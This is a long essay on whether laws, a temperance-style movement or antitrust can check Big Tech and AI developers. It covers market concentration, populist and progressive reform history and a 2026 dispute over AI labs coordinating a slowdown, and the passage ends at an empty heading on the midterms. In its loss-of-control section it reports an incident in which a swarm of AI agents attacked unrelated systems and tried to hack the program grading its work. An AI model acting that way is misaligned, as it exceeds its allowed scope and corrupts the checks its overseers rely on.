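# Can new laws or a temperance movement curb AI harms without the capacity to hold concentrated power to account?

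## The question, the people who raised it and the terms they use

Big Tech usually means the five largest US platform companies: Alphabet (which owns Google), Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. A platform is a service that other people use to communicate or trade on terms set by its owner. Public discontent with these companies goes back about a decade. It has spread to artificial intelligence (AI) and AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

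In 2025 and 2026, American and European writers proposed two ways to curb AI harms. Some want new laws, won by a politics that sets ordinary people against a corporate elite. Others want a moral movement, modeled on the temperance campaigns against alcohol, to change how people regard their phones, feeds and chatbots. Both groups look back to earlier American reform, above all to the period from the 1880s to 1920, when reformers took on railroads, trusts, unsafe food, bought elections and drink. Both proposals also raise the question of whether either can work if no public body can see what a powerful company does, prove that it broke a rule and make it change.

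### The Hypertext forum

David Dagan, who directs editorial and academic affairs at the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, laid out the problem in late 2025, introducing a forum of four essays in the center's online publication, Hypertext. In his account, governments had already taken action. The European Union had brought antitrust actions against Apple, Meta, Amazon and Google, and had passed laws setting standards of conduct and content for large platforms. In the United States, antitrust cases against Amazon, Google and Meta had reached the courts, and Amazon had settled a separate suit for $2.5 billion. Injured users and state attorneys general were suing the social media companies much as lawyers had sued the tobacco industry in the 1990s.

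But Dagan judged that all this fell far short of giving the public "a lasting grip" on the sector. Meanwhile, AI had spread without any comprehensive federal policy to limit its risks. In August 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compared eight jurisdictions and still found no comprehensive AI statute at the US federal level.

One explanation is that the discontent was always shallow. Dagan quotes the investor Erik Torenberg, who sees it as a fight between the media and the technology industry in which the public took little part. Dagan counters with a 2024 Pew Research Center finding that nearly 80 percent of Americans thought social media companies had too much power. About half have consistently wanted heavier regulation of technology companies. The survey is only partial evidence against Torenberg's view, since people can tell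 a pollster that a company is too powerful without ever changing their votes or subscriptions because of it.

The forum's contributors identify other obstacles. The journalist Christopher Allbritton describes a "fragmentation flywheel", in which platforms exploit their users and spend the profits on building the platforms those users flee to next. He adds that press exposure, which once forced the Standard Oil monopoly to accept regulation, loses its power when the monopolist also owns the means of publicity.

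Adam Garfinkle, in the Niskanen Center's *Blinded by the glare*, gives two reasons for public passivity. The first is that people addicted to distraction seldom notice their addiction, because each new distraction takes their attention away from any sign of trouble and nearly everyone around them behaves the same way. The second is that the companies have more influence over the federal government than it has over them. By his count, the five companies earned about $1.68 trillion in 2024, roughly double the US defence budget. They all oppose regulation and antitrust action, whereas the government is made up of agencies with different aims.

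The historian Jennifer Burns, also writing for the Niskanen Center, points out that reformers needed about sixty years to tame industrial capitalism. Brink Lindsey calls for a temperance movement against excessive media use.

Dagan adds that organising takes time. He cites Martin Gurri's observation in *The Revolt of the Public* that digital technology is good at generating protest but much less suited to building durable movements. Industrial workers also struggled to build lasting organisations. The Knights of Labor, a union that cut across ethnic divisions, grew rapidly and then lost its place to the American Federation of Labor, which concentrated on skilled workers. The Congress of Industrial Organizations worked out how to represent everyone in a single industry only decades later. Unions are the standard example of countervailing power, meaning organised power that checks a company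 from outside.

### Populist, progressive and temperance opposition

Critics of Big Tech disagree about what kind of problem it is. In *Platform Temperance*, published in autumn 2025, the journalist Max Read describes a growing number of pundits and politicians who compare social media with tobacco, opioids or sugar, and who base their criticism on health and morality rather than on the size of the companies. The writer Derek Thompson had called one version of this criticism "touch-grass populism", but Read calls it "progressive in the original sense", by which he means a middle-class reform ideology concerned with general welfare after a sweeping change in technology. He reserves the word "populist" for the campaign to break up monopolies.

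The original sense refers to the Progressive Era, the period of US reform from about 1890 to 1920. Factories and railroads had transformed the economy, and competing firms had combined under common control as trusts. Rodgers and Gordon-Farleigh recall in *Atlantic Crossings* (2026) that until then city and national governments had only a limited capacity to regulate. Reformers, many of them educated professionals, pressed for antitrust and consumer protection laws, cleaner elections, safer work and limits on drink. Brookings' *Big Tech won. Now what?* is one of many recent pieces that liken the owners of today's platforms to the industrial barons of that time. The Populists, with a capital P, were a separate group who supported the People's Party, a farmers' party of the 1890s.

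The populist case, with a small p, is that the people must use law to take power back from a corporate elite. Ami Fields-Meyer, a former White House adviser, made this case in The Contrarian in 2026, when he urged Democrats to turn anger at data centres into a mandate for limiting the power of the "tech elite" as a whole. Its economic branch is antimonopoly, the view that corporate size and control threaten democracy as well as raise prices. This view is also called neo-Brandeisian, after Louis Brandeis, the Progressive Era lawyer who later sat on the Supreme Court.

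Tim Wu of Columbia University, whose book *The Age of Extraction* is the subject of Chicago Booth Review's *Capitalisn't* (2025), argues that platforms take money from everyone else without giving net value in return and make switching to a competitor exhausting. The remedy that fits this diagnosis is structural, meaning an order that changes what a company owns. A conduct remedy leaves the company whole and orders it to behave differently. Matt Stoller and Bharat Ramamurti argued for break-ups, a structural remedy, in WNYC's December 2025 debate *Tech Titans or Tyrants*.

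The economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato writes in *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (Social Europe, 2026) that populist leaders often portray regulatory agencies and independent courts as obstacles, and that large technology firms have their own reasons to see them the same way. A movement that wins power by attacking these institutions may weaken the bodies it would need to enforce its own laws. His American examples are proposals to weaken independent agencies and reduce antitrust enforcement. Antimonopolists want the opposite, so the criticism applies only to some populists.

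Progressive and regulatory opponents of Big Tech start from the harm a product does and ask which rule, tax or liability would reduce it. The column that prompted Read's essay, Joel Wertheimer's *Treat Big Tech like Big Tobacco* in The Argument, is a clear example. Wertheimer, a lawyer, points out that the trouble with cigarettes was that they were too cheap, so a complaint about monopoly prices would have missed the problem. Platforms, he writes, "are big because they are a problem".

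His remedy is to narrow Section 230, the 1996 US law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post. Platforms would lose that protection if their recommendation algorithms learn by trial and error what keeps people watching, and people harmed by the products could sue. On this view, size can even be an advantage, because a large company has the money to pay damages.

A temperance movement tries to reduce a harmful habit, first by persuasion and later also by law, with prohibition as its extreme form. Its original method was moral suasion, which uses argument, example, praise and blame but no legal force. In *The need for a media temperance movement*, Lindsey (2023) takes as his model the American campaign that began in the 1820s, rather than the later one that led to Prohibition, and he credits the earlier campaign's greatest successes to moral suasion. He defends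 this approach by arguing that addicts have conflicting wants. A person may desperately want a drink and also desperately want to be free of that desire, and persuasion can strengthen the wish to be free without a ban on drinking.

Read groups taxes, liability and personal restraint under the name "Platform Temperance". For a question about public bodies, it is better to separate them, because a tax needs a collector and a liability rule needs a court, while a family can agree to put its phones away at dinner without either. Read is sympathetic to the movement but wary of it. He warns that, like the reform movements of the late nineteenth century, it can produce sober policy or "paternalistic, pseudoscientific" moral panics, and he cites the TikTok ban as an example of where loose thinking of this kind can lead.

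The historical record only partly supports Read's line between populists and progressives, which sorts present-day proposals better than it sorts the reformers of 1910. *Taking a Big Stick to Big Tech*, a review in the Claremont Review of Books of Senator Josh Hawley's book on Big Tech, argues that Theodore Roosevelt was a progressive reformer and never a populist. A 2025 essay in Phenomenal World says antimonopoly policy was "always an afterthought" for the original progressives. Yet The American Prospect counts Brandeis himself among the Progressive Era reformers. In a 1982 article discussed in the Claremont Review of Books' *The Fate of Progress*, the historian Daniel Rodgers concluded that Progressives had no common creed and spoke three "languages of discontent", one of which was antimonopoly.

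### What counts as an AI harm

In this debate, AI includes the recommendation algorithms behind social media feeds as well as chatbots and other generative systems. Some harms fall on users. Wertheimer's examples include a chatbot that explains to a teenager how to injure themselves. Other harms fall on workers and communities. Fields-Meyer mentions companies that track their workers' every move, landlords and supermarkets that use AI to set prices, and towns that must negotiate alone with the builders of data centres. Public debate can also suffer when a few companies decide what many people see, and according to MediaJustice's *Media Capture Report* (2026), social media has overtaken television as the main source of news in the United States. Models can also do damage through their own actions. An AI agent is a model that acts through software tools, and Prabhakar and colleagues note that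 it can take several steps and change an outside system before a person reviews the result. This concern is greatest with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

### Regulatory capacity

Regulatory capacity is what lets a public body make a powerful company comply. It consists of legal authority, independence, money, expertise, information and remedies. *Capacity in regulation* (Lodge and Mennicken, 2017) explains why legal powers alone are not enough to judge it. Regulators with similar powers have performed rather differently, and the paper points to underlying factors such as the level and stability of funding, the number and skills of staff, and the ability to obtain and process information. Lodge and Mennicken report criticism of the old belief that independence is essential to high performance, but they think strong regulation is highly unlikely where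 a company can undo any decision by appealing to politicians, or delay it for years in court.

One part can be missing while others are present. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 allows the government to request information and issue guidance, but the only remedy for non-compliance is to disclose it publicly. Prabhakar and colleagues point out that the Act provides for no fines on private companies.

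A lack of information can be harder to fix. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) deals with AI systems that developers use internally but do not release. To establish that a law covers such a system, a regulator may need to know how much computing power went into training it or what it can do, but it cannot demand these facts until it has established that the law applies. Expertise depends partly on staff numbers. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that METR, an organisation that evaluates the risks of frontier models, employs 30 people for that fairly narrow task, while two units of the EU's AI Office are responsible for enforcing European rules on agents, and it remains unclear how they divide the work.

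Some statistical evidence comes from the neighbouring field of misinformation regulation. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026) compares an index of formal legal powers with measures of how well countries are run. The index had practically no correlation with government effectiveness (about −0.03) and a weak negative correlation with the rule of law (about −0.26). Broad powers on paper are therefore no sign of an effective administration. But the dataset has no consistent record of staffing, funding or caseloads, so these figures describe the general quality of a country's government, not the capacity of any particular regulator.

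### The argument under test

Several of these writers hold parts of the following argument, but none of them states it as a whole. It is a reconstruction.

1. Concentrated private power causes many AI harms, or shields them from correction.
2. A law changes a powerful company's conduct only if some body can observe that conduct, prove a breach and impose a remedy that bites.
3. A moral movement changes users' habits, and cannot reach harms that do not pass through users' choices.
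4. So neither a law nor a moral movement suffices without regulatory capacity.

Concentrated private power here means a few companies' ability to decide matters for many people who cannot easily leave and cannot overrule them. Wertheimer would dispute at least half of the first step, because he thinks competition for attention is rampant and the harm lies in what the companies compete to do. The mention of shielding allows the reply that a feed might be just as addictive if a small company ran it, but a small company could not pay for the lobbying and litigation that block or delay a rule.

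The second step refers to "some body" rather than a regulator because courts can also carry it out. In a lawsuit, both sides must hand over relevant documents, and a judge or jury decides whether the company broke the law and may award damages. Wertheimer calls litigation "the lowest-cost regulator for AI". If he is right, much of the capacity that matters is in the courts and among the lawyers who bring cases, and a count of agency staff would leave it out.

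The third step depends on the fact that harms reach people in different ways. People can avoid some of the harm of a social media feed by scrolling less, but a tenant cannot avoid a landlord's pricing software that way, and self-restraint among users does not stop an AI agent from altering another organisation's systems. Its weak point is the assumption that a moral movement affects only users. Movements also change how people vote and where they are willing to work, and even Lindsey wants enforced age limits on social media alongside persuasion.

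The conclusion is that laws and movements are insufficient without capacity, which is a weaker claim than that they are useless. Either might do some good alone, and either might be how a country acquires the capacity it lacks. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) makes a similar claim. It accepts that greater regulatory capacity brings risks of abuse but calls such capacity "probably fundamental" to any regime that can respond to fast-changing technology. That claim covers regulation alone, and only the third step extends it to moral movements.

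## What concentrated power over data and communications is, and which AI harms come from it

The argument under test begins with the claim that concentrated private power causes many AI harms or shields them from correction. A company may have power over a market, a gateway that others must use, what people see and hear, or government, and it can have one of these kinds of power without the others.

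### Four kinds of power

Market power is the ability to charge more, or offer less, without losing many customers. On social platforms it comes largely from network effects: people stay with a service because so many others use it. A person who dislikes Facebook can open an account elsewhere in minutes but cannot bring her relatives along. In *Islands of Algorithmic Integrity* (2025), the law professor Aziz Huq attributes concentration in social media to network effects and high barriers to entry. The clearest example in AI is chips, because developers train and run most models on processors that Nvidia designs, and moving their software to another maker's hardware is costly.

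A company has gateway power when others must go through it to reach customers or do their work. Amazon runs the marketplace where independent sellers find buyers, sets their fees, ranks their goods and sells its own goods beside them. In AI, a start-up that wants to train a large model usually rents computers from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, all of which also develop models. Google also has an advantage in distribution because it can put its Gemini assistant on Android phones and in its search page, while a rival has to persuade people to seek it out. According to Techdirt's *Every Despot Needs A Chokepoint*, once a chokepoint exists, governments and political movements try to exploit it, as does the company that owns it.

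Companies gain power over what people see and hear by selecting what reaches them. YouTube's ranking system picks a few videos for each viewer from an enormous supply. A chatbot narrows the choice further, because it usually gives one answer where a search engine gives a list. Its developer chose the training data, and the user cannot tell what the developer left out.

Political power is the ability to shape, delay or block what government does. Companies get it through lobbying, campaign money, public contracts and expertise that officials lack. In the Capitalisn't episode *Why We Should Tax Digital Advertising With Paul Romer*, the economist warned against underestimating the platforms' ability to capture government for their own benefit. AI developers have begun to use this power too. In 2026 they asked both Congress and federal regulators for an exemption from antitrust law, according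 to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

### Measuring concentration

Competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. They square each company's percentage share of a market and add up the squares. If four companies hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the index is

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

If a court splits the largest company into equal halves, two shares of 20 percent replace the share of 40 percent. Their squares add 400 + 400 to the index instead of 1,600, so it falls from 3,000 to 2,200. A market of *n* equal companies scores 10,000 divided by *n*, so the split takes this market from the equivalent of about 3.3 equal companies to about 4.5. It would still be highly concentrated under the 2023 US merger guidelines, which apply that label to any market above 1,800.

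The calculation assumes that both halves keep their customers, which is doubtful for a social platform because of network effects. If users moved from one half to the other until the two had 38 percent and 2 percent of the market, the index would climb back to 2,848. The economist Yanis Varoufakis argues in Project Syndicate's *Big Tech Cannot Be Regulated* that breaking up Facebook or TikTok would enrage users, who chose these services because everyone else is there.

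The index also depends on how the analyst defines the market. Facebook has a large share of services for keeping up with friends, but a much smaller share of everything that competes for people's attention. A simple calculation also ignores ownership links, so it treats Google and Anthropic as unconnected rivals even though Google has invested in Anthropic. Because the index covers one market at a time, it doesn't show when a company is fairly large in five connected markets.

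The legal scholar Guggenberger (2023) argues that antitrust scrutiny begins at levels of concentration far above those at which a market still supports a wide range of voices. In his view, a company's control of a bottleneck in public debate is harmful however the company gained it, and even if the company uses it benevolently. A market can therefore have a modest concentration score while a company in it has a great deal of power over what people see and hear.

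### How concentrated AI is

AI depends on a chain of markets, and some are far more concentrated than others. By most estimates, Nvidia sold at least 80 percent of the AI processors that data centres bought in 2025. An 80 percent share alone adds 6,400 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration.

Cloud computing has a much lower concentration score, but that score overstates how much choice some AI developers have. Amazon held about 30 percent of the world market in 2025, Microsoft about 20 and Google about 13. Those shares contribute roughly 1,470 points, and the other providers are too small to lift the total past 1,800. The score covers the whole market, including every company that rents a server to run a website. Fewer suppliers can provide the tens of thousands of linked AI chips that some developers need.

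Researchers have no agreed unit for measuring a company's share of training data or distribution. Google owns YouTube, and Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, so both have a large store of material that rivals cannot use as freely, and billions of existing users to whom they can offer an AI assistant.

Another reason models are hard to score is that a developer's share depends on whether one counts subscribers, revenue or text processed. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, treats four laboratories as the biggest: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's company, formerly xAI). If those four held the whole market, the lowest possible index would be 2,500.

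AI model developers compete hard with one another. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes a handful of companies racing for market share and investors' money, and he judges that Anthropic is now beating OpenAI "at its own game". Open-weight developers add to the pressure by publishing trained models for anyone to download and run, which gives customers an alternative. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) of "a sizable number of actors" able to build powerful AI. He has an interest in describing the market that way, but the change of leader that Karpf describes supports him. Although they compete closely, model developers depend on much the same few suppliers of chips and computing.

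### Whether size causes the harm

Wertheimer's claim that platforms are "big because they are a problem" rests on similar evidence from consumer technology. In The Argument, he points out that Google seemed to have no rival in search until ChatGPT appeared, and that TikTok upended Meta's dominance of social media. Recommended short videos on TikTok, YouTube and Meta's Reels then replaced feeds of friends' posts. On this account, the companies became big because their products, already harmful, were good at holding attention.

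He also cites research in which people were happier when someone paid them to stay off social media, and a study finding that many people use TikTok and Instagram for fear of missing out, although they would prefer not to. The second finding offers some support for his opponents. If people stay on a service because everyone else is there, its size helps keep them there and makes the harm worse.

A reader who commented beneath Read's essay on platform temperance put the objection another way. The reader wrote that producing so much low-grade content takes a great deal of capital, and asked how harms to health could reach this scale if the companies were smaller. This is a fair point about the reach of any one company, but a weaker one about total harm, because ten companies could each run a similar feed for a tenth of the public. In *A Tax That Could Fix Big Tech*, Romer objects to business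 models that erode shared norms, and adds that the threat grows as the companies get bigger and know more.

In *The Limits of Antimonopoly Law as a Solution*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the legal scholar Genevieve Lakier (2020) argues that divestiture, an order to sell off part of a company, addresses economic concentration and little else. She thinks surveillance for profit, political disinformation and anonymous harassment have other causes. After a break-up, each successor company could keep the same privacy policy and the same rules about who may speak.

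She allows that breakups could help indirectly. Users with a real alternative could demand better treatment, and smaller companies might have less influence over legislators. But she expects these gains to be modest, because network effects would still make it hard for users to leave, selling user data might be too central to the business for any competitor to give up, and the pieces of a broken-up Google or Facebook would still be large and profitable.

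Antimonopolists could also regulate platforms as public utilities, obliging them to serve all users on fair and equal terms. This would address conduct that a break-up would not. Lakier thinks it would almost certainly violate the First Amendment, because platforms edit the speech they carry. The Supreme Court accepted a duty to carry other people's speech in *Turner Broadcasting*, but it relied on evidence that the local cable company had a monopoly in 99 percent of American communities. Facebook and Google have no comparable monopoly. The court's later decision in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge quotes in Purser and Wertheimer's *Mad Libs* (2025), supports her reading because it compares platforms' curated feeds to the work of traditional publishers and editors. Lakier would have Congress subsidise local newspapers and restrict what platforms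 do with user data, both of which she considers constitutional.

### Five harms and a hypothetical break-up

We can turn Lakier's reasoning into a general test for AI harms by asking whether a harm would shrink, persist or grow if a court split up the company responsible for it.

Addictive design would probably persist, and might grow, if platforms faced more competition. The nearest thing to a natural experiment is the rise of TikTok, which gave Meta's users a serious alternative and led to more short-video feeds. Chatbots could follow the same course. In Chicago Booth's *Are Big Tech's Regulators 'Cowards'?*, Tim Wu worries that AI products that foster emotional relationships with users will deepen people's dependence on platforms. A company competing for market share has a strong incentive to build such products.

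The effect of a breakup on scams is harder to predict. Read describes how platforms cut their moderation teams after Musk bought Twitter in 2022, and how fraud and spam then flooded in, faster still once generative AI made them cheap to produce. A dominant company can tolerate this because its users have few other places to go, so more choice might help a little. But each successor would have less money to spend on detection, and a swindler banned from one service could start again on the next, so most of the harm would probably persist.

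Breaking up Meta would reduce the harm from surveillance somewhat. If Instagram and WhatsApp left Meta, no single company could combine data from Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp into one profile of a person. But each successor that relied on advertising would still collect as much data as it could, which is why Lakier turns to privacy law. Her proposal would also tighten the weak rules on how government obtains this data, since government access is a risk however many companies hold it.

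Job loss depends on what a model can do and how much an employer saves by using it. If two developers sold the same ability instead of one, the price would probably fall and employers would adopt it sooner, so displacement would persist or grow. Local journalism has lost work for another reason, as advertisers moved their money to Google and Facebook. Lakier expects that breaking up these companies would help little there too, because even without WhatsApp, Facebook would attract more advertising than the *Cleveland Plain Dealer*.

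Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developer's intentions and the developer cannot stop it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei cites an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in which a swarm of agents attacked systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program that graded its work. He adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened at other companies, including his own. In *Pacing consensus*, Sloan (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who thinks that no laboratory has solved alignment (making a model do what its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. If a court split one of these laboratories, both resulting companies would have the same unsolved problem, and each would have one more rival.

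### Racing, collusion and the request for a waiver

The extra rival matters because the laboratories are in a race. All of them might be better off if everyone slowed down, but one that slowed alone would lose ground to the others. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described this as a growing consensus among American developers. By then, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework to slow development. In a January essay quoted in Lockwood's *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, Amodei predicts that the intensity of the commercial race will make it increasingly hard to focus on the risks of autonomous systems. If he is right, a break-up would increase the danger.

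Competition can also raise standards. Amodei says he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why they did so, and that those companies then nearly always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top", though he accepts that the race to the bottom is very real. Breaking up a laboratory would also divide its computers and staff, which might slow both halves for a while.

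On 12 September 2026 Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as an employee, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what the others did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He warned that some of the coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support, and he asked the US government to mediate or to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). By that evening, Berkowitz reports, Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had endorsed the general idea. Altman added that OpenAI saw no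 need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work.

Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They argue that the leaders' public statements amounted to an illegal agreement to progress more slowly than they would under competition, and that this reduces the value of their subscriptions. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also argues that AI is too dangerous to leave to private agreements between profit-seeking companies. The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation, or for an exemption.

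A joint pause carries a real legal risk, which Felstead (2026) explained in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* three months before the suit. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most such agreements against their harms, but they ordinarily condemn an agreement between competitors to limit output without hearing any justification, and a joint pause has that form. Even if a court heard justifications, safety might not count as one. In *National Society of Professional Engineers*, an association defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the defence as an assault on the basic policy of the Act.

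The legal risk of a pause depends on how companies design it. Felstead sees little risk if each laboratory decides for itself under public pressure, because there is then no agreement. A formal pact carries the most risk. An arrangement in which each company contracts separately with a common auditor, who tests models and triggers pauses, falls in between. Verification, duties to notify the others and penalties for defecting make a pause credible, but they are also good evidence of an agreement. On this analysis, the subscribers will need to show more than that four executives praised the same idea on the same day. But the prospect of years in court and triple damages could deter a company's lawyers even from an arrangement that might be lawful.

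Lawyers and commentators disagree about whether the companies need an antitrust exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), asked contributors whether antitrust law should treat a coordinated slowdown as ordinary safety cooperation or as conduct that requires special protection. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, says existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said their call would otherwise look like a bid for regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates.

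Amodei had already answered part of this charge. In an August post that The Code archived, he says that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. His example is SB 53, a California law that exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. Such exemptions protect challengers, but they do less to address the possibility that the leaders could compete less hard with one another once they had agreed on a pace. Karpf raises a more basic objection, asking why the industry should police itself at all when the man proposing the pace runs the company that is ahead.

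A statute would remove most of the conflict with antitrust law. Felstead writes that obeying a law that required developers to stop at defined capability thresholds would plainly not be a conspiracy, although he considers such a law unlikely in the near term. In November Amodei outlined legislation that would include audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI systems that build their own successors. Some public body would then have to decide when a model had crossed a threshold and check that work had stopped. Antitrust law can forbid a private agreement to slow down, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for setting a safe pace.

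### How concentrated power can prevent correction

Surveillance is the only one of the five harms that a break-up would clearly reduce, and then only in part. The case for the premise therefore depends mostly on its other claim, that powerful companies can stop anyone from correcting a harm, whatever caused it.

Allbritton's argument about the press rests on a change in how news reaches people. Standard Oil sold fuel, and reporters who investigated it could reach readers without its permission. Today the monopolist "owns the megaphone", in Allbritton's phrase, which the introduction to the Niskanen Center forum quotes. Many readers would come across an exposé in a feed that the accused company ranks.

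This goes too far as a claim about suppression. Lakier notes that Facebook and Google, unlike a cable monopoly, cannot keep a speaker off every other platform. The Facebook Files, a collection of leaked company documents, reached a wide public in 2021. Wertheimer, in his debate with Purser, says they showed at the very least that Facebook knew it was causing depression among teenagers. The argument is more convincing as a claim about money. Lakier describes how the advertising that paid for local newspapers to uncover scandals has moved to the platforms. A scandal can then go unreported because nobody can afford to cover it, even if no one tries to suppress it.

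In a Niskanen Center essay, Garfinkle attributes the companies' size to what he calls the Net Effect, the tendency of digital technology to concentrate transactions that used to be dispersed. A digital company can meet new demand by adding servers, which is far easier than building factories, and only the computing needs of AI have begun to make capital a serious constraint. By his count, the five companies and a few others, such as Oracle, make up about 34 percent of the value of the US stock market. They also hold government contracts and give money to congressional campaigns. Garfinkle sees a collective action problem in which the companies want the same things from Washington, while the government, though the larger organisation, fails to coordinate because its agencies pursue conflicting aims.

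Some of his evidence points the other way. He describes Nvidia, AMD and Intel as apparent victims of extortion after the government claimed shares or revenue from them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies have the upper hand. The waiver request is a further complication, because the AI developers who wanted the waiver were also asking for regulation. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that they had some support in the Senate. But according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, the head of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both regulation and an antitrust shield. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out.

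Trump resisted the companies' request, but Fortune reports that he also rejected the calls for regulation, which left the companies to set the pace of development.

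## The populist case for new laws, and what Congress has done with it

Populists are not surprised that AI companies still set their own pace. They argue that a small elite holds power without answering to anyone, and that the institutions that should restrain it, including regulators and the leaders of both parties, mostly serve it. They also argue that ordinary people are the majority and, once angry enough, can elect a legislature that takes the power back by law. People on the left and the right both make this argument, and they disagree mainly about which institutions the elite has won over.

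### Left and right versions

Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham University, gave a left-wing version of the populist case in her book *Break 'Em Up* (2020), which describes monopolies as private government over people who never voted for them. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have since called for a national moratorium on new AI data centres, which Sanders argued would give democracy time to catch up with the technology. A moratorium would require little state capacity, because Congress would not have to agree on which harms matter most and inspectors could see from the road whether anyone was building a data centre. But companies could keep training and selling models using the data centres they already have.

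For Democratic campaigners, the argument is also a way to win elections. The New Republic's *Wedge Issues* made this case in November 2025, after the effect of data centres on utility bills helped Democrats win several state races. For *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’*, Winsor (2026) interviewed five Democratic pollsters and strategists who thought their leaders were wasting the opportunity and blamed big money, timidity and short-term campaign incentives. He cites a poll by Navigator Research in which 65 percent of voters agreed that AI executives are "part of a corrupt elite" that profits from harmful, addictive products and uses the money to manipulate politics. The statement makes several accusations at once, so it is hard to tell which ones voters believe. In the same poll, 62 percent of swing voters trusted neither party to manage the effects of Big Tech, social media and AI.

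Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, set out a right-wing version of the populist case in *The Tyranny of Big Tech* (2021). According to the Claremont Review of Books, he accuses the platforms of taking private data, addicting children and suppressing dissenting opinions, and so weakening citizens' capacity to govern themselves. He also complains that unelected experts took control of government from the common man in the early twentieth century. He would make each company choose between running a platform and producing goods and services. Companies would lose Section 230 protection unless they let an outside auditor check their political neutrality. He would also put the Justice Department in charge of antitrust enforcement, because he thinks the Federal Trade Commission has been too friendly with the industry. The neutrality audit is in tension with the rest of the book, since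 it would give considerable power to another group of unelected experts.

More recently, conservatives have argued over preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate rejected the plan 99 to 1. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, writing in Compact, accuses the White House of pursuing the same policy afterwards against the wishes of its own supporters. His institute's polling found that Trump voters opposed the moratorium by two to one and all voters by three to one. Toscano wants the administration to give families, religious believers and workers a formal role in making AI policy, and to negotiate a settlement between them and Silicon Valley. The working group, council and committee he proposes would advise the president but have no power to give companies orders.

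Left and right populists agree that a few technology executives have too much power, that Washington has protected them and that states should stay free to regulate AI. Janssen (2026), in *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*, treats Sanders and Bannon, Trump's former strategist, as one of the unlikely pairings that the backlash against AI has produced. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) reports that lawmakers of both parties have warned about the capital, information and political power that a few companies now hold. The two sides agree much less about remedies. For example, Hawley wants platforms to stop removing conservative opinions, while many Democrats wanted them to remove more falsehoods.

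### The People's Party and Theodore Roosevelt

American populists once asked for much more than Hawley's remedies or the data centre moratorium. In the platform it adopted at Omaha in July 1892, the People's Party complained that a few people had built colossal fortunes from the labour of millions. It demanded a graduated income tax, postal savings banks, and government ownership of the railroads, the telegraph and the telephone. It reasoned that the telegraph and telephone, like the post office, were necessary for transmitting news. A modern equivalent would be a publicly owned Facebook or ChatGPT.

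The Populists also wanted a constitutional amendment placing railroad employees under strict civil service rules if the government took over the railroads, so that an administration could not use the extra jobs to increase its own power. The party won about a million votes for president in 1892 and faded after 1896. In 1913 the country adopted two of the party's causes, the income tax and the direct election of senators. The telegraph and telephone stayed in private hands, apart from a year of federal control around the end of the First World War.

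Hawley presents Theodore Roosevelt as the last great champion of a republican tradition that distrusted "bigness". The Claremont Review of Books objects that Roosevelt did not oppose bigness as such. He brought a few famous antitrust suits but came to doubt them, because they took years and depended on how judges read the Sherman Act. After the 1904 election he concentrated on regulation and pressed Congress to expand the powers of the Bureau of Corporations, a federal agency that investigated companies. His successor, William Howard Taft, started more antitrust suits in one term than Roosevelt had in nearly two.

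The reviewer shares Hawley's wish to break up Big Tech but dislikes Roosevelt's regulatory programme, and recommends Taft to Republicans as a model instead. The same facts could support the opposite conclusion, because Roosevelt had tried litigation before he asked for a stronger agency.

### The midterms of November 2026

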